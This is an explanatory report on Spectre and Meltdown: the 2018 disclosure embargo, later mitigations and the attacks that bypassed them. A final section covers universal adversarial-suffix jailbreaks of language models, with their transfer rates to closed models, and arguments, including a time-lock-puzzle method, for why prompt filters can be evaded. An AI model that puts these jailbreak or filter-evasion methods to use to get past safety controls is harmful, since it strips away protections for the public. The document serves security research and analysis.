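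Then an AMD engineer wrote to the Linux kernel's public mailing list that AMD's processors did not need the new defence because they did not let programs make speculative reads of privileged data. Readers could infer that Intel's did. Jake Williams of the security firm Rendition Infosec told SearchSecurity that the message was "either intentional or unbelievably careless" and gave readers a roadmap to the flaws. On New Year's Day, a blogger who usually took little interest in security pieced the clues together from public sources, starting with LWN's article, and labelled the result guesswork.

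On 2 January 2018, the technology site The Register published *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign*. It reported that a fundamental design flaw in Intel's chips had forced programmers to rework the Linux and Windows kernels, and that the updates would slow computers down. By the next day, a doctoral student at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam had written a program that used the flaw to read kernel memory. The Register added this to its article, which m3griffi (2018) copied to a university mailing list.

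Google and the chip makers then abandoned the planned date. Google (2018) explained that press reports and growing speculation had raised the risk that someone would exploit the flaws. They disclosed the flaws on 3 January, 216 days after Horn's report.

The outsiders had found Meltdown but not Spectre. The Register described a flaw in Intel's chips that a change to the kernel would fix, which does not match Spectre, and Corbet found the full story "even worse than had been expected". Spectre stayed secret because developers worked on its patches in private. Cook explained in Sydney that they had little choice, because the words "speculative execution" alone would have revealed the flaw. Many experts reviewed the Meltdown defence in public, which exposed the flaw, while few people checked the secret Spectre patches.

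### Those who got no warning

Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, which carried a Wall Street Journal report, described how unevenly the news had spread among cloud companies. Microsoft, Google and Amazon announced soon after the leak that they had largely protected their customers. Bryan Cantrill, chief technology officer of Joyent, a smaller cloud company owned by Samsung, said that others had had a six-month head start and that his company was "scrambling". DigitalOcean, another small competitor, was still testing a defence on 19 January. The web host Divio switched its customers' sites to read-only while it waited for patches. Corbet, who moderated the Sydney panel, worried that early warning had become a competitive advantage for the largest companies.

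Debian was also not told about the flaws during the embargo. Kroah-Hartman objected to this most strongly, because he believed that most Linux users run either Debian or their own version of the kernel. Community projects do not buy processors in bulk, so they have no account manager at Intel to ask.

No government agency had a role in the response. The Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from news reports, and a White House official wrote that the National Security Agency had not known of them. CERT/CC learned of them on the day of publication, so it had no time to prepare before it advised people to replace their processors.

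During the embargo, Intel told some Chinese companies about the flaws. The computer maker Lenovo confirmed that it had prepared in advance, and a person familiar with Alibaba said that its cloud business had also known. Senator John Thune, chairman of the Senate commerce committee, later said that Huawei was among those informed. Williams, a former National Security Agency employee, called it a "near certainty" that the Chinese government knew, because it routinely monitors such conversations.

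Nobody has shown that the Chinese government learned anything this way. The researchers in the Journal's report knew of no misuse, Alibaba called the suggestion baseless, and Lenovo pointed to its non-disclosure agreement. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2018, a man in the audience who said he was one of the Lenovo employees involved told the speakers that about a dozen people there had known, all based in the United States. Including these companies made practical sense because Lenovo has to send updates to the owners of its computers and Alibaba runs a large cloud. The same reasoning would also have justified including Joyent and Debian.

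### Updates that did harm

Once the news was out, companies released their updates quickly, and some caused damage. Manion listed several of the harmful updates in his Senate testimony. Intel's microcode update for Spectre variant 2 made computers unstable. A Windows update stopped some machines with AMD processors from starting. Other updates disabled antivirus programs, broke a tool for connecting to office networks and left some Lenovo computers inoperable under SUSE's version of Linux.

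The worst error was in the first Meltdown update for Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008, which let any user read the kernel's memory and take complete control of the machine. Meltdown itself only lets an attacker read memory, so owners who installed this update were in more danger than before.

Linux developers had similar trouble with Spectre. Gleixner recalled three competing sets of patches, "all broken", and a discussion that made no progress because nobody had enough information. After ten days he asked the others to stop, rest and "put the heads back on the chickens". Corbet said on the Sydney panel that some of the patches did not fix what they were supposed to.

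The early publication shortened the embargo by only six days out of 222, which cannot explain much of these problems. Manion attributed them to the complexity of the processors and operating systems, the technical depth of the flaws and, in some cases, a lack of lead time. The lack of lead time came mostly from the way the companies ran the embargo, since the Linux maintainers had learned of Spectre only two weeks before publication. The effect of lead time can't be tested directly, but the Linux patches allow a fair comparison. Those for Meltdown, which dozens of people had seen for weeks, caused much less trouble than those for Spectre.

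Users also had to decide whether to install the updates at all, a question that ordinary patches rarely raise. Manion advised the owners of systems that must never stop, such as industrial controls, to test thoroughly first. He thought that individual users might gain little from installing them. Red Hat's security manager, Christopher Robinson, had rated the flaws "important" rather than critical, and said that his company patched more dangerous ones every year. The flaws put people who shared a computer with strangers most at risk, chiefly the customers of cloud companies.

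### The companies' case before Congress

In January 2018 the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked seven companies, including Intel, AMD, Arm, Google and Microsoft, why they had kept the flaws secret and whom they had told. All replied that they had followed standard industry practice, and none had notified CERT/CC or its government counterpart, US-CERT, before publication.

Intel (2018) gave the fullest defence of the embargo, in a letter to the committee. The company first told a small group that could develop defences about the flaws, then a larger group of customers that could test and install them. It had to involve customers because it sells parts, not finished computers. Intel argued that if the flaws had become public sooner, attackers might have built working exploits before any defence existed. Cook, who worked for Google, made the same point in Sydney: if the news had broken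 in July, fixes would have been months away. Doerr found it "honestly shocking" that the secret had lasted more than six months with thousands of people working on it.

These are good reasons for an embargo, and the kernel developers who complained about the secrecy mostly accepted them but objected to how Intel ran it. Intel also argued that telling more companies would probably not have produced defences any sooner. Linux is a counterexample, because work on Meltdown sped up when the x86 maintainers joined, and the defences for Spectre suffered because the maintainers joined so late.

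Intel gave a similar reason for not warning the operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. An attacker needs to run code on the target machine, and most industrial control systems do not run outside software, so Intel judged the risk low. It also argued that early warning would not have sped up the defences and would have made a leak more likely. The company had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January, but news of the flaws leaked before it could.

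The other companies mostly deflected responsibility. Google presented itself as a neutral finder that lets the affected companies decide whom to tell. Arm said it could not repair the chips itself because it only licenses designs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*. Linton later said more bluntly that Google had left out the government because it wanted only people who could help solve the problem, "and there was nothing that they could have done with this knowledge".

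The Senate's commerce committee wrote to 12 organisations and held a hearing on 11 July 2018. Intel declined to testify. Thune said only IBM had contacted the US government before publication, but Arm's chief marketing officer, Joyce Kim, said her company had too. Her statement is consistent with Arm's reply to the House only if Arm told some agency other than US-CERT. Senator Bill Nelson, the committee's senior Democrat, called the failure to tell the government "baffling and also inexcusable".

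Manion was milder. He judged the process "reasonably successful" because competitors had worked together and large providers had protected many users at once. But he thought the companies had put too much weight on preventing a leak. As a result, he said, defenders of critical infrastructure were taken by surprise and wasted effort on understanding the problem, and the flaws drew more attention than the actual risk deserved. He also disagreed with Linton's test of who can help, arguing that people who keep essential services running need accurate information before the public has it, even if they cannot write a patch.

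Manion did give the companies credit for one argument, about fairness. Governments are customers and regulators, and they may also want to use a flaw for spying, so a company that sells worldwide has to decide which governments it can tell. Microsoft had a scheme that warned qualifying governments five days before publication, but the flaws became public six days early, a day before that warning would have been due. Manion did not think that one global coordinator could handle every such case. He suggested a more formal network of national coordinators, but conceded that companies might be reluctant to work with bodies tied to governments.

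### How long twenty organisations can keep a secret

Both sides agreed that an embargo becomes riskier as more organisations join it. How much riskier it becomes also depends on how long it lasts. To illustrate, suppose each informed organisation has a 0.5% chance of leaking in any given month, independently of the others. The real figure is unknown.

Each organisation then has a 0.995 probability of keeping the secret through a given month. With 20 organisations, the probability that the embargo holds for one month is 0.995^20, or about 90%. Over seven months there are 20 × 7 = 140 chances of a leak, and the probability falls to 0.995^140, or about 50%. Over three months there are 60 chances, and it is about 74%. The table adds a larger group for comparison.

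| Organisations informed | 1 month | 3 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 74% | 50% |
| 60 | 74% | 41% | 12% |

If each organisation has the same independent chance of leaking each month, sharing a secret with 60 organisations for one month is as risky as sharing it with 20 for three. This is the reasoning behind Manion's advice that embargoes should be shorter when more organisations are involved. Even a small, very careful group has only a 50% chance of keeping a secret for seven months.

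The assumption leaves out how this embargo ended. No insider is known to have leaked the secret to the press. Outsiders inferred it from the defences, which had to appear in public shortly before the planned date, so the risk rose sharply towards the end. The model also omits the chance that someone finds the flaw independently, which grows with time however few people know about it.

A three-month limit on the embargo might have meant publishing without new microcode, because chip makers needed months to write it and test it on many kinds of processor. One way around this is to tell people in stages. The chip makers could have worked alone at first, then brought in the operating system developers, and told cloud companies and governments only in the last few weeks. Intel did roughly this, but it told the people who had to write the Linux patches far too late.

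### New rules for the next embargo

Some practices changed within months. Several companies told the US government about further variants of Spectre more than a month before the flaws became public in May 2018. But in a letter to CERT/CC on 17 July, Thune and Representative Greg Walden, who chaired the House committee, said it was still unclear whether companies "had enough time to test and implement patches" before publication, according to Federal Times' *Tech vulnerability disclosure process is flawed, lawmakers warn* (2018).

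The next large test was L1TF, the Intel flaw that became public in August 2018. Gleixner (2018) wrote in *Handling of embargoed security issues* that this time Intel told the kernel developers reasonably early and let everyone involved talk to each other. The developers set up an encrypted mailing list so that they could review patches together almost as usual. He wrote that for an embargo to work, whoever controls the information must tell the developers in time, hold nothing back, and not restrict who can talk to whom.

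Not all of his colleagues were as satisfied. Kosina (2018) opened the same discussion, in *Handling of embargoed security issues*, by citing L1TF, Meltdown and Spectre as proof that the community was not ready. He acknowledged that the patches had arrived in time, but said the work had done lasting personal and professional harm to almost everyone who took part. Gleixner himself pointed out a problem that good will cannot solve. Linux relies on automated services to test every public patch on many kinds of computer, and in 2018 those services had no way to test secret patches.

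Non-disclosure agreements, the contracts companies use to make recipients of a secret liable for leaking it, were also an obstacle. The Linux kernel community is not a formal body, so no one can sign for it. Bringing in an expert could mean separate negotiations with lawyers during an emergency.

By 2019 the community had written its own process for handling embargoed hardware flaws, which Gleixner presented at a conference that year.

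1. A hardware company reports the flaw to a dedicated hardware security team, whose members are publicly listed.
2. The team checks the report. If it is valid, the team chooses the kernel developers who know the affected code best, and sets up an encrypted mailing list for them.
3. The company gives these developers the full details, and they can bring in other experts as needed.
4. They write and review the patches on the list, and coordinate the publication date with the rest of the industry.
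5. When the embargo ends, the patches go public.

Instead of a non-disclosure agreement, every developer who joins accepts a memorandum of understanding and pledges to keep the information confidential. The team removes anyone who breaks the pledge from the current case and its mailing lists, and does not invite them to later cases. The memorandum describes this as "a highly effective deterrent in our community". That is plausible for people whose careers and reputations depend on working on the kernel, but the threat would mean little to an outsider, and the memorandum offers a company no compensation for a leak.

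Gleixner reported that all the major companies had agreed to the process and that work on later flaws had become "almost business as usual". Kroah-Hartman, who had been one of Intel's harshest critics, said in 2018 that the company had improved. He also described a new back channel through which Linux and Windows developers were fixing bugs for each other.

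## Spectre mitigations and the attacks that defeated them, 2018–2026

The kernel developers needed their new process often, because researchers kept finding attacks of the same kind. By November 2018 one team had demonstrated seven more (Schneier 2018, *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks*). The longest contest has been over Spectre variant 2, in which an attacker makes the processor mispredict where a jump will go. Chip makers and kernel developers have replaced or extended their defences against it several times, usually because someone had shown how to bypass them.

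### From retpoline to saferet

In 2018, Linux developers rewrote indirect branches using retpoline, a technique from Google. According to Intel's *Retpoline*, an operating system cannot easily manage the predictor for indirect branches, so a retpoline bypasses it. It replaces each indirect branch with a return, the instruction that goes from a subroutine back to the code that called it. The processor predicts returns from a separate list, the return stack buffer, which records where recent calls came from. A retpoline puts a harmless address at the top of that list just before the return, so the processor runs harmless code while it waits for the real destination.

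AMD at first recommended a simpler defense than retpolines, which was to put an instruction before each indirect branch to make the processor wait. In 2022 researchers showed that this was not enough, and AMD began recommending ordinary retpolines instead.

Retpoline works only if returns are safer to predict than indirect branches. In 2022 Wikner and Razavi showed in *RETBLEED* that an attacker can misdirect returns too. On Intel chips, when the return stack buffer runs empty, the processor can fall back on the predictor that retpoline was meant to bypass. On AMD chips, the processor can mistake a return for an indirect branch. Retbleed read kernel memory at 219 bytes per second on Intel's Coffee Lake and 3.9 kilobytes per second on AMD's Zen 2.

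Intel and AMD chips then needed different defences. For Intel chips, Thomas Gleixner and Peter Zijlstra proposed counting the kernel's calls and refilling the return stack buffer before it ran empty, as Corbet (2022) reported in *Stuffing the return stack buffer*. AMD introduced jmp2ret, which replaces every return in the kernel with a jump to one shared return instruction. The kernel clears the prediction for that instruction each time a program calls the kernel.

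Jmp2ret clears false predictions only once, on entry to the kernel. In *INCEPTION*, Trujillo, Wikner and Razavi (2023) planted theirs after that point. AMD's chips predict whether an instruction is a branch before decoding it, so an attacker can make the chip act as if it had reached a call where the program has none. Each phantom call adds an address of the attacker's choice to the return stack buffer, and a loop of them fills many entries. The attack affected every generation of AMD's Zen processors then on sale. On Zen 4 it leaked 39 bytes per second and obtained the file of password hashes in 40 minutes in 6 of 10 trials.

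AMD's next defence, saferet, cleans up the buffer immediately before every return. The kernel makes a call just to put a safe address at the top of it, adjusts its own records so that the call has no other effect, and then returns. The processor always predicts the safe address, which is always wrong, and corrects itself a moment later. After the clean-up, the kernel has only two instructions left to execute, and the second is the return. In August 2026 two researchers at MIT showed how to interfere between the clean-up and the return, using a technique they called Interrupt Injection.

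### Intel's separation of kernel and user predictions

Newer Intel chips have a hardware defence called enhanced indirect branch restricted speculation (eIBRS), and AMD later built an equivalent. eIBRS stops the kernel from using branch destinations that the processor learned while running ordinary programs, a separation that the chips of 2018 lacked. It came closer to a fix than any software defence, but researchers have since got past it in three ways.

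Branch History Injection (2022) exploited how the predictor chooses among destinations. For some branches the choice depends on a record of recent jumps, which an ordinary program could still shape before calling the kernel. The predictor would then send the kernel to a destination learned from the kernel's own earlier jumps, but at the wrong moment. The attack seemed to need eBPF, which loads small programs into the kernel, so switching eBPF off for ordinary users looked sufficient. In 2024 the InSpectre Gadget project showed that the attack worked without eBPF. Intel then recommended that older chips clear the record on every entry to the kernel, and that newer ones use a hardware setting that isolates it.

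Training Solo (2025) described attacks that used code already inside the kernel both to train the branch predictor and to leak data through the resulting misprediction, so separating the kernel from ordinary programs did not stop them. Some of the attacks relied on the small filter programs that Linux accepts from any user. Intel recommended clearing the processor's record of recent branches after these filters run, and added a new instruction to do so.

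In the same year, Branch Privilege Injection attacked eIBRS itself. Intel's predictor updates slightly late, and the researchers exploited the delay to let an ordinary program plant predictions for the kernel.

As with Intel's repair for Meltdown, the hardware enforced a rule that covered only part of the problem. Engineers had separated the stored destinations, but they had not separated the record used to select among them or isolated the kernel's predictions from each other.

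### Interrupt Injection

Trujillo and Yan described the attack in *TONTOU*, short for "time of neutralization to time of use". They noticed that most of these defences, on both Intel and AMD, clean or isolate the predictor some time before the processor uses it. The designers had assumed that an attacker could do nothing in between.

Interrupts make that assumption unsafe. An interrupt is a signal, such as one from a keyboard or a timer, that makes the processor pause its current work and run a short piece of kernel code called a handler. Linux lets any program set timers to the nanosecond.

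1. The attacker's program sets a timer and calls the kernel.
2. The kernel's defence cleans the predictor.
3. The timer goes off, and the processor runs the handler before the kernel has used the clean predictor.
4. The handler leaves new traces in the predictor. On AMD chips, the attacker uses Inception's phantom calls to choose what they are. On Intel chips, the attacker relies on the handler making much the same jumps every time.
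5. The kernel resumes, and the processor follows the planted prediction.

The researchers tested four processors with all default defences on. They measured how often they could make a timer go off during a kernel call. They then measured how often the kernel followed a false prediction, averaged over 100 runs of 100,000 tries each.

| Processor | Defence | Best rate of timers hitting the kernel call | False predictions followed |
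|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Zen 2 | saferet | 97% | 0.75% |
| AMD Zen 4 | saferet | 99% | 0% |
| Intel Cascade Lake Refresh | record cleared by software | 11% | 0.037% |
| Intel Arrow Lake | record isolated by hardware | 45% | 0.22% |

Even the lowest nonzero rate was 37 successes in 100,000 tries. To check the cause, the researchers deliberately broke the test only in the tries where an interrupt had landed, and the false predictions disappeared. The rate was zero on Zen 4 because Inception does not reach the top entry of the buffer there, though the researchers think a later version might reach it. The Intel protection that failed on Arrow Lake held on the older Raptor Lake, so chips that list the same defence may implement it differently.

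These tests used code that the researchers had added to the kernel. For the Intel chips, they also had the kernel copy 8,192 bytes between cleaning and use to lengthen the gap. The results show that an interrupt can spoil the defence, but not that an attacker could steal anything from an ordinary Intel machine.

On Zen 2, the attack worked even against an unmodified saferet in Linux 6.14. A second program widened the gap of two instructions by repeatedly pushing them out of the cache, so that the processor had to fetch them again. In about 2% of tries, the timer then landed in the gap while the attacker controlled the values needed for a leak. Linux hides the kernel's position in memory by changing it at each start, but the attack found it in all 10 attempts, in a median of 548 seconds. It then read 4,096 random bytes at 5.47 bytes per second, with 91.97% accuracy.

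Finally, the researchers looked for the file where Linux stores password hashes, which are scrambled versions of passwords that an attacker can test guesses against. They made the system load the file by trying to log in, then searched memory for a page beginning with "root". The attack located the file in 5 of 10 attempts and took 18 minutes on average.

At 5.47 bytes per second, an attacker can read a 32-byte encryption key in about six seconds. If each byte independently has a 91.97% chance of being right, the whole key is right only 0.9197^32, or about 7%, of the time. If the attacker reads the key five times, which takes about half a minute, and accepts any byte value that appears at least three times, each byte is right 99.5% of the time and the whole key about 86% of the time. A slow leak is therefore enough to steal a small secret whose location the attacker knows. Copying 8 gigabytes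 of memory, which took Meltdown four to five hours, would take more than 40 years at this rate.

Retbleed had read memory on the same generation of AMD chips about 700 times as fast. The two attacks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the later defences evidently left attackers much less to exploit.

### Three answers to one report

Trujillo and Yan reported the attack to AMD and Intel on 5 February 2026 and to Arm on 21 April, then presented it publicly on 6 August.

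AMD treated it as a flaw to patch. Two of its engineers wrote a Linux patch, dated 2 June, that detects an interrupt during the saferet sequence and sets the processor's working values as if the sequence had finished, so that no return instruction runs afterwards. AMD's bulletin lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected and attributes the problem to the way Linux implements saferet. The Hacker News found that the bulletin gave no kernel version, no link to the patch and no entry in the public catalogue of flaws. An administrator would have had to know the patch's title to check whether a machine was protected.

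Intel paid the researchers a bonus but made no changes. In *TONTOU* (2026), a notice published on 10 August, Intel classed the behaviour with Branch History Injection and similar attacks, which its existing guidance addresses, and said it had not observed a real-world end-to-end attack on its processors. Arm also said its existing guidance covers the risk. It acknowledged that some of its chips might show aspects of the behaviour, but said an attacker would not gain direct control over the predicted destination.

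The researchers replied that false predictions are "a necessary but not sufficient condition for a Spectre attack". An attacker on Intel would also need a gadget at a place the kernel already jumps to. Earlier work had found such gadgets in Linux, so the researchers believed a complete attack was possible. They also objected that Intel's guidance does not mention interrupts and that Linux's default defences do not stop the technique.

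Intel is right that nobody has shown a complete attack, and the lengthened gap in the Intel tests makes it hard to judge how close they came to one. But its claim that existing guidance covers the problem is weak, because the kernel followed false predictions with the default defences on. Branch History Injection also looked impractical without eBPF until someone showed otherwise. Anyone running strangers' programs on Intel machines has reason to plan for a complete attack.

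Intel also has a harder technical problem than AMD. Cleaning the predictor again after the interrupt suits AMD's saferet, but on Intel the attack needs only a consistent record of jumps, and a second cleaning would make that record more consistent. The standard remedy could therefore make the attack more reliable, as MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* pointed out. Newer Intel chips have an instruction that should help. Blocking interrupts while the kernel runs would make the computer too unresponsive.

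### Why Chrome moved secrets to other processes

The defences against variant 2 protect the kernel from programs. Variant 1 also works inside a single program, and web browsers were the worst case because they kept private data in the same process as scripts from untrusted websites. Browsers relied on JavaScript to keep the two apart by checking every access a script made.

Five Google engineers who worked on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, tried to restore that separation in software but gave up. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) reports that they could build a universal read gadget, a routine that reads any address in its own process despite the language's checks. A JavaScript version read more than 10 bytes per second using only an imprecise clock.

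They tried each way of stopping it and measured the cost on Octane, a standard JavaScript benchmark:

- **Making the processor wait at every branch.** The benchmark ran 2.8 times slower, and some parts of it 5 times slower.
- **Taking away precise clocks.** An attacker can build a clock from a second thread, as Kocher and colleagues had done, or repeat the leak until the difference in timing is large enough for any clock to register.
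- **Masking.** The program calculates the result of each check a second time, by arithmetic that the processor doesn't predict, and uses it to turn a forbidden address into a harmless one. Masking positions in lists cost 10%, and masking every read that follows a check cost 19%.

Masking was the most promising mitigation, and the engineers proved that it stops variant 1 in a simplified model of a processor. In practice it was fragile, because the masking calculation is redundant whenever the processor guesses correctly, so an optimizing compiler may delete it. One V8 engineer accidentally added an optimization that did.

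Variant 4 defeated the mitigations altogether. To save time, a processor may run a read before it has finished an earlier write to the same memory address, so the read briefly gets the old value. A program cannot detect this, because there is no check whose result it could recalculate. Protecting even one part of V8 would have meant redesigning the script compiler, perhaps over years, with no guarantee of complete protection. The browser's millions of lines of other code would have needed protection too.

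This argument shows that engineers with a large budget and full control of their own code found no complete way for software to protect a process on the chips then in use. It does not show that software can never do so. As late as August 2026, Davoli, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) wrote in *dfence* that software cannot tell when a read has received an outdated value in this way.

Chrome's developers released some of the masking and clock defences in versions 64 to 67, then moved to site isolation, which puts content from different websites into different processes. A malicious script can still read all the memory of its own process, but that memory no longer contains another site's passwords. Unlike the other mitigations, site isolation limits what an attacker can reach rather than trying to stop the attack. However, Chrome now depends on the processor to keep processes apart, which is the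 kind of boundary that variant 2 threatens. A script is less able to attack that boundary than the MIT researchers were, because they could run any program on the machine.

### What the defences cost

The slowdown from these defences varies greatly with the method and the work the computer is doing. The defences against Retbleed slowed Linux by up to 14% on AMD chips and 39% on Intel chips, according to the researchers' figures in Wikipedia's *Retbleed*. Trujillo, Wikner and Razavi measured the slowdown from the most thorough defence against Inception on older chips, which wipes the whole branch predictor instead of cleaning one entry. Davoli and colleagues collected figures for defences against variants 1 and 4.

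| Defence | Where measured | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Defences against Retbleed | Linux on affected AMD chips | up to 14% |
| Defences against Retbleed | Linux on affected Intel chips | up to 39% |
| Wiping the whole predictor | AMD Zen 1 and Zen 2 | 93–239% |
| Waiting at every branch (variant 1) | SPEC2017, a general benchmark | 300% |
| Masking everything that could leak (variant 1) | SPEC2017 | about 150% |
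| Switching off early reads (variant 4) | the team's own encryption benchmarks | up to 56% |

More complete defences give up more of the benefit of speculative execution. Compiler developers first masked only the addresses or values of reads, then found that data could leak in other ways and extended the masking. The 150% figure is for the extended version. Intel and AMD provided a switch to disable the early reads behind variant 4, but left the reads enabled by default. They evidently judged that most customers would prefer the remaining risk to the slowdown.

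Davoli and colleagues proposed a division of work between chip and program that slows programs less. Their new instruction, dfence, marks one value that must not leak, and the processor withholds that value from later instructions until it has confirmed its guesses. The average slowdown was below 1% on encryption code with carefully marked secrets, running on an experimental processor design, so it could be quite different in an ordinary browser or operating system. Using dfence would also require new chips.

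### Attacks outside the laboratory

It is much harder to establish how often criminals or spies have used Spectre than how often researchers have. Trujillo and Yan ran their experiments on their own machines and accessed no one else's data. Intel's statement that it had not observed a real-world attack covered only Interrupt Injection on Intel chips.

A successful attack would also be hard to notice, because it would leave the victim's files and programs unchanged. Mcilroy and colleagues pointed out that speculative execution can leak data but cannot change it, since the processor discards the results. This contradicts part of Schneier's January 2018 forecast, which said later flaws of this family would let attackers alter or delete data, whereas the Spectre attacks described here only read it.

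Such attacks are likely to be rare, because the attacker must already be running a program on the victim's machine, and someone in that position can often use an ordinary software bug, which is faster and more reliable. Spectre attacks also need a lot of preparation for each target. The MIT exploit relied on pieces of code at exact positions in one version of the Linux kernel and on the behaviour of one generation of processor, and it still failed to find the password file half the time.

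Those reasons are weakest for cloud computing, because customers can run any program they like. A spy who wants one customer's encryption key might accept an hour of preparation and a leak of five bytes per second. But cloud companies install new defences quickly, and AMD asked the MIT researchers for permission to warn those companies before publication. If few attacks have happened in the cloud, nobody can say how much that is due to the defences and how much to the difficulty of the attack.

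## Universal adversarial suffixes and universal jailbreaks, 2023–2026

In July 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety showed that language models from competing companies share a weakness, as the processors affected by Spectre do.

Earlier jailbreaks used elaborate invented scenarios to get chatbots to drop their refusals, but each one took ingenuity to write, and developers could often block it easily. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the process in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program generated universal adversarial suffixes, which are strings of mostly meaningless text that a user adds to the end of a request the model would otherwise refuse. It found them by trial and error on models that anyone can download, using those models' internal numbers to guide the search.

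### One string for many requests and many models

A suffix is universal if it works on many different requests. To measure this, the team wrote 500 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and dangerous instructions. They built a suffix for one model using 25 of the requests, then tried it on 100 others. The suffix for Vicuna, a small open model, worked on 98 of the 100, and the one for Meta's Llama 2 worked on 84. The team counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success, whether or not the model's instructions would have worked, so the figures measure how often refusals failed, not how dangerous the answers were.

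Transfer means that an attack built against one model also works on another. It matters because the search for an attack needs a model's internal numbers, which companies such as OpenAI keep secret. The team had not planned to attack those companies' models. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, they were discussing their results on Meta's open chatbot when one of them, Zifan Wang, decided to try the attack on ChatGPT, and they were surprised that it worked.

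They then systematically tested whether suffixes built on Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of small open models, transferred to closed models. The table shows the percentage of 388 new requests that each closed model answered.

| Model | Request alone | With one suffix | With any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
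| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column is closest to what a real attacker would achieve, since an attacker can try several strings. The figures for PaLM 2 are somewhat inflated, because the team sampled eight answers to each request and counted a success if any of them complied. One of the researchers also reworded the requests that GPT-3.5 still refused, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and got nearly all of them answered.

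Zou and colleagues warned against reading much into how rarely their attacks worked on Claude 2. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, so attacks built on it probably work best on OpenAI's models. Anthropic's chat site also seemed to screen messages with a separate filter before they reached the model. The researchers still got a harmful answer from Claude 2 by adding a manual step before the request.

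Why the attacks transfer between models is uncertain. Zico Kolter, one of the paper's authors, said that nobody knew (Kolter (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*). He did not believe that similar architecture was the reason, and Vicuna's link to ChatGPT could not explain why the attacks worked on other companies' models. He thought the most likely cause was that all these models learn from much the same text and so pick up the same patterns, some of which mean nothing to people. If he is right, the weakness comes from shared training data and affects the whole class of models. Engineers could identify the part of a processor that caused Spectre, but nobody can identify the equivalent part of a language model, so developers don't know what they would have to redesign.

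### A few days' notice

The paper came out on Thursday 27 July 2023. Metz (2023) reported in The New York Times that the researchers had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their methods earlier that week. The paper also lists Meta among the companies told. The companies therefore had a few days' warning, compared with 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown.

The researchers held back some of the strings, printed only fragments in the paper, and cut detailed dangerous instructions from the answers they showed. But they published the method and the code, which anyone competent could use to make new strings. They defended this by arguing that the method was simple, that its parts had appeared in earlier research, and that any dedicated team would have found it. They also argued that handmade jailbreaks were already circulating, so the extra harm would be small "for the time being".

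That was a reasonable judgment in 2023. Kolter conceded that a chatbot's dubious tutorial on hot-wiring a car was not very dangerous when the internet offered worse. The argument would be weaker now. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that models first matched the institute's biology and chemistry experts on open-ended questions in 2024 and later beat them by up to 60%.

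A longer embargo would have achieved little. The embargo on Meltdown gave developers time to finish a defence, but in 2023 the model developers had no comparable defence to build. They could quickly block the strings they had seen, but defending against new ones was an open research problem. None of the companies promised a fix in their statements to Metz. Anthropic's Michael Sellitto said that "there is more work to be done", OpenAI said it was consistently working on making its models more robust, and Google said it would keep improving its guardrails.

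Zou and colleagues predicted on the paper's web page that some of the exact strings would soon stop working, and said it was unclear whether developers could ever fully patch the behaviour. In December 2023, more than four months after publication, Kolter typed a suffix into ChatGPT in front of an audience. He had warned them that it worked about half the time on GPT-3.5 and less easily on GPT-4, but it worked on the first attempt. Kolter said Anthropic had done better because it had extended Claude 2's protection to Claude 1. His team could still break Claude 1 with a little manual work.

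Meta had fewer options than the others because it could not change copies of its model that people had already downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute notes that users of such open-weight models can disable any filters and cheaply remove the trained refusals. Owners of vulnerable processors were likely to want an update, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it has no reason to install one.

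### Why blocking known strings leaves the flaw in place

The suffixes in the 2023 tests were 20 tokens long. A model such as Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000^20, or about 10^90, possible strings. Nobody knows how many of them work as jailbreaks. If only one in 10^70 does, there are about 10^20 working strings, and a developer who found and blocked a billion of them would have blocked one in a hundred billion.

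Training a model on examples of an attack works better than keeping a list, because the model also learns to resist similar attacks. This method, called adversarial training, is the most effective defence researchers have found for image-recognition systems, which have had the same problem for a decade. Even there, according to Zou and colleagues, companies almost never use the best methods, because they take a lot of computing, make the system worse at its ordinary work, and usually stop only a narrowly defined kind of attack. When an audience member asked Kolter whether training a model on the strings would protect it, he answered that an attacker who can see inside the model would find a different string. He said the old strings would stop transferring to a closed model after such training, but he expected that attackers might train a copy of it and search again. He thought it remained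 to be seen whether that would work.

A filter that detects nonsense, which few honest users type, could catch most of the 2023 suffixes without listing any, but it would miss jailbreaks written in ordinary language. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), a New York Times report, described how researchers in Italy used poetic language to get past the safety controls of 31 AI systems. Blocking verse would stop a few criminals but also inconvenience many customers. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, reviewed the many ways attackers change the script, formatting or language of a request while keeping its meaning. They concluded that filtering by wording alone is fragile, and that a robust system also has to detect meaning, strengthen the model itself and control what happens after it answers.

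### What a filter can't do in theory

Counting strings does not prove that a good enough filter is impossible, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved an impossibility result for filters that screen prompts before they reach a model.

The argument relies on filters using less computation than models. Suppose a filter can run for one second on each prompt and the model can run for a minute. An attacker encrypts a forbidden request as a time-lock puzzle, which anyone can solve, but only through a calculation of a chosen length that extra computers cannot shorten. If the calculation takes ten seconds, the model has time to recover the request and the filter doesn't. The puzzle can also be disguised so well that the filter cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one, so it must either let the attack through or block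 harmless prompts too.

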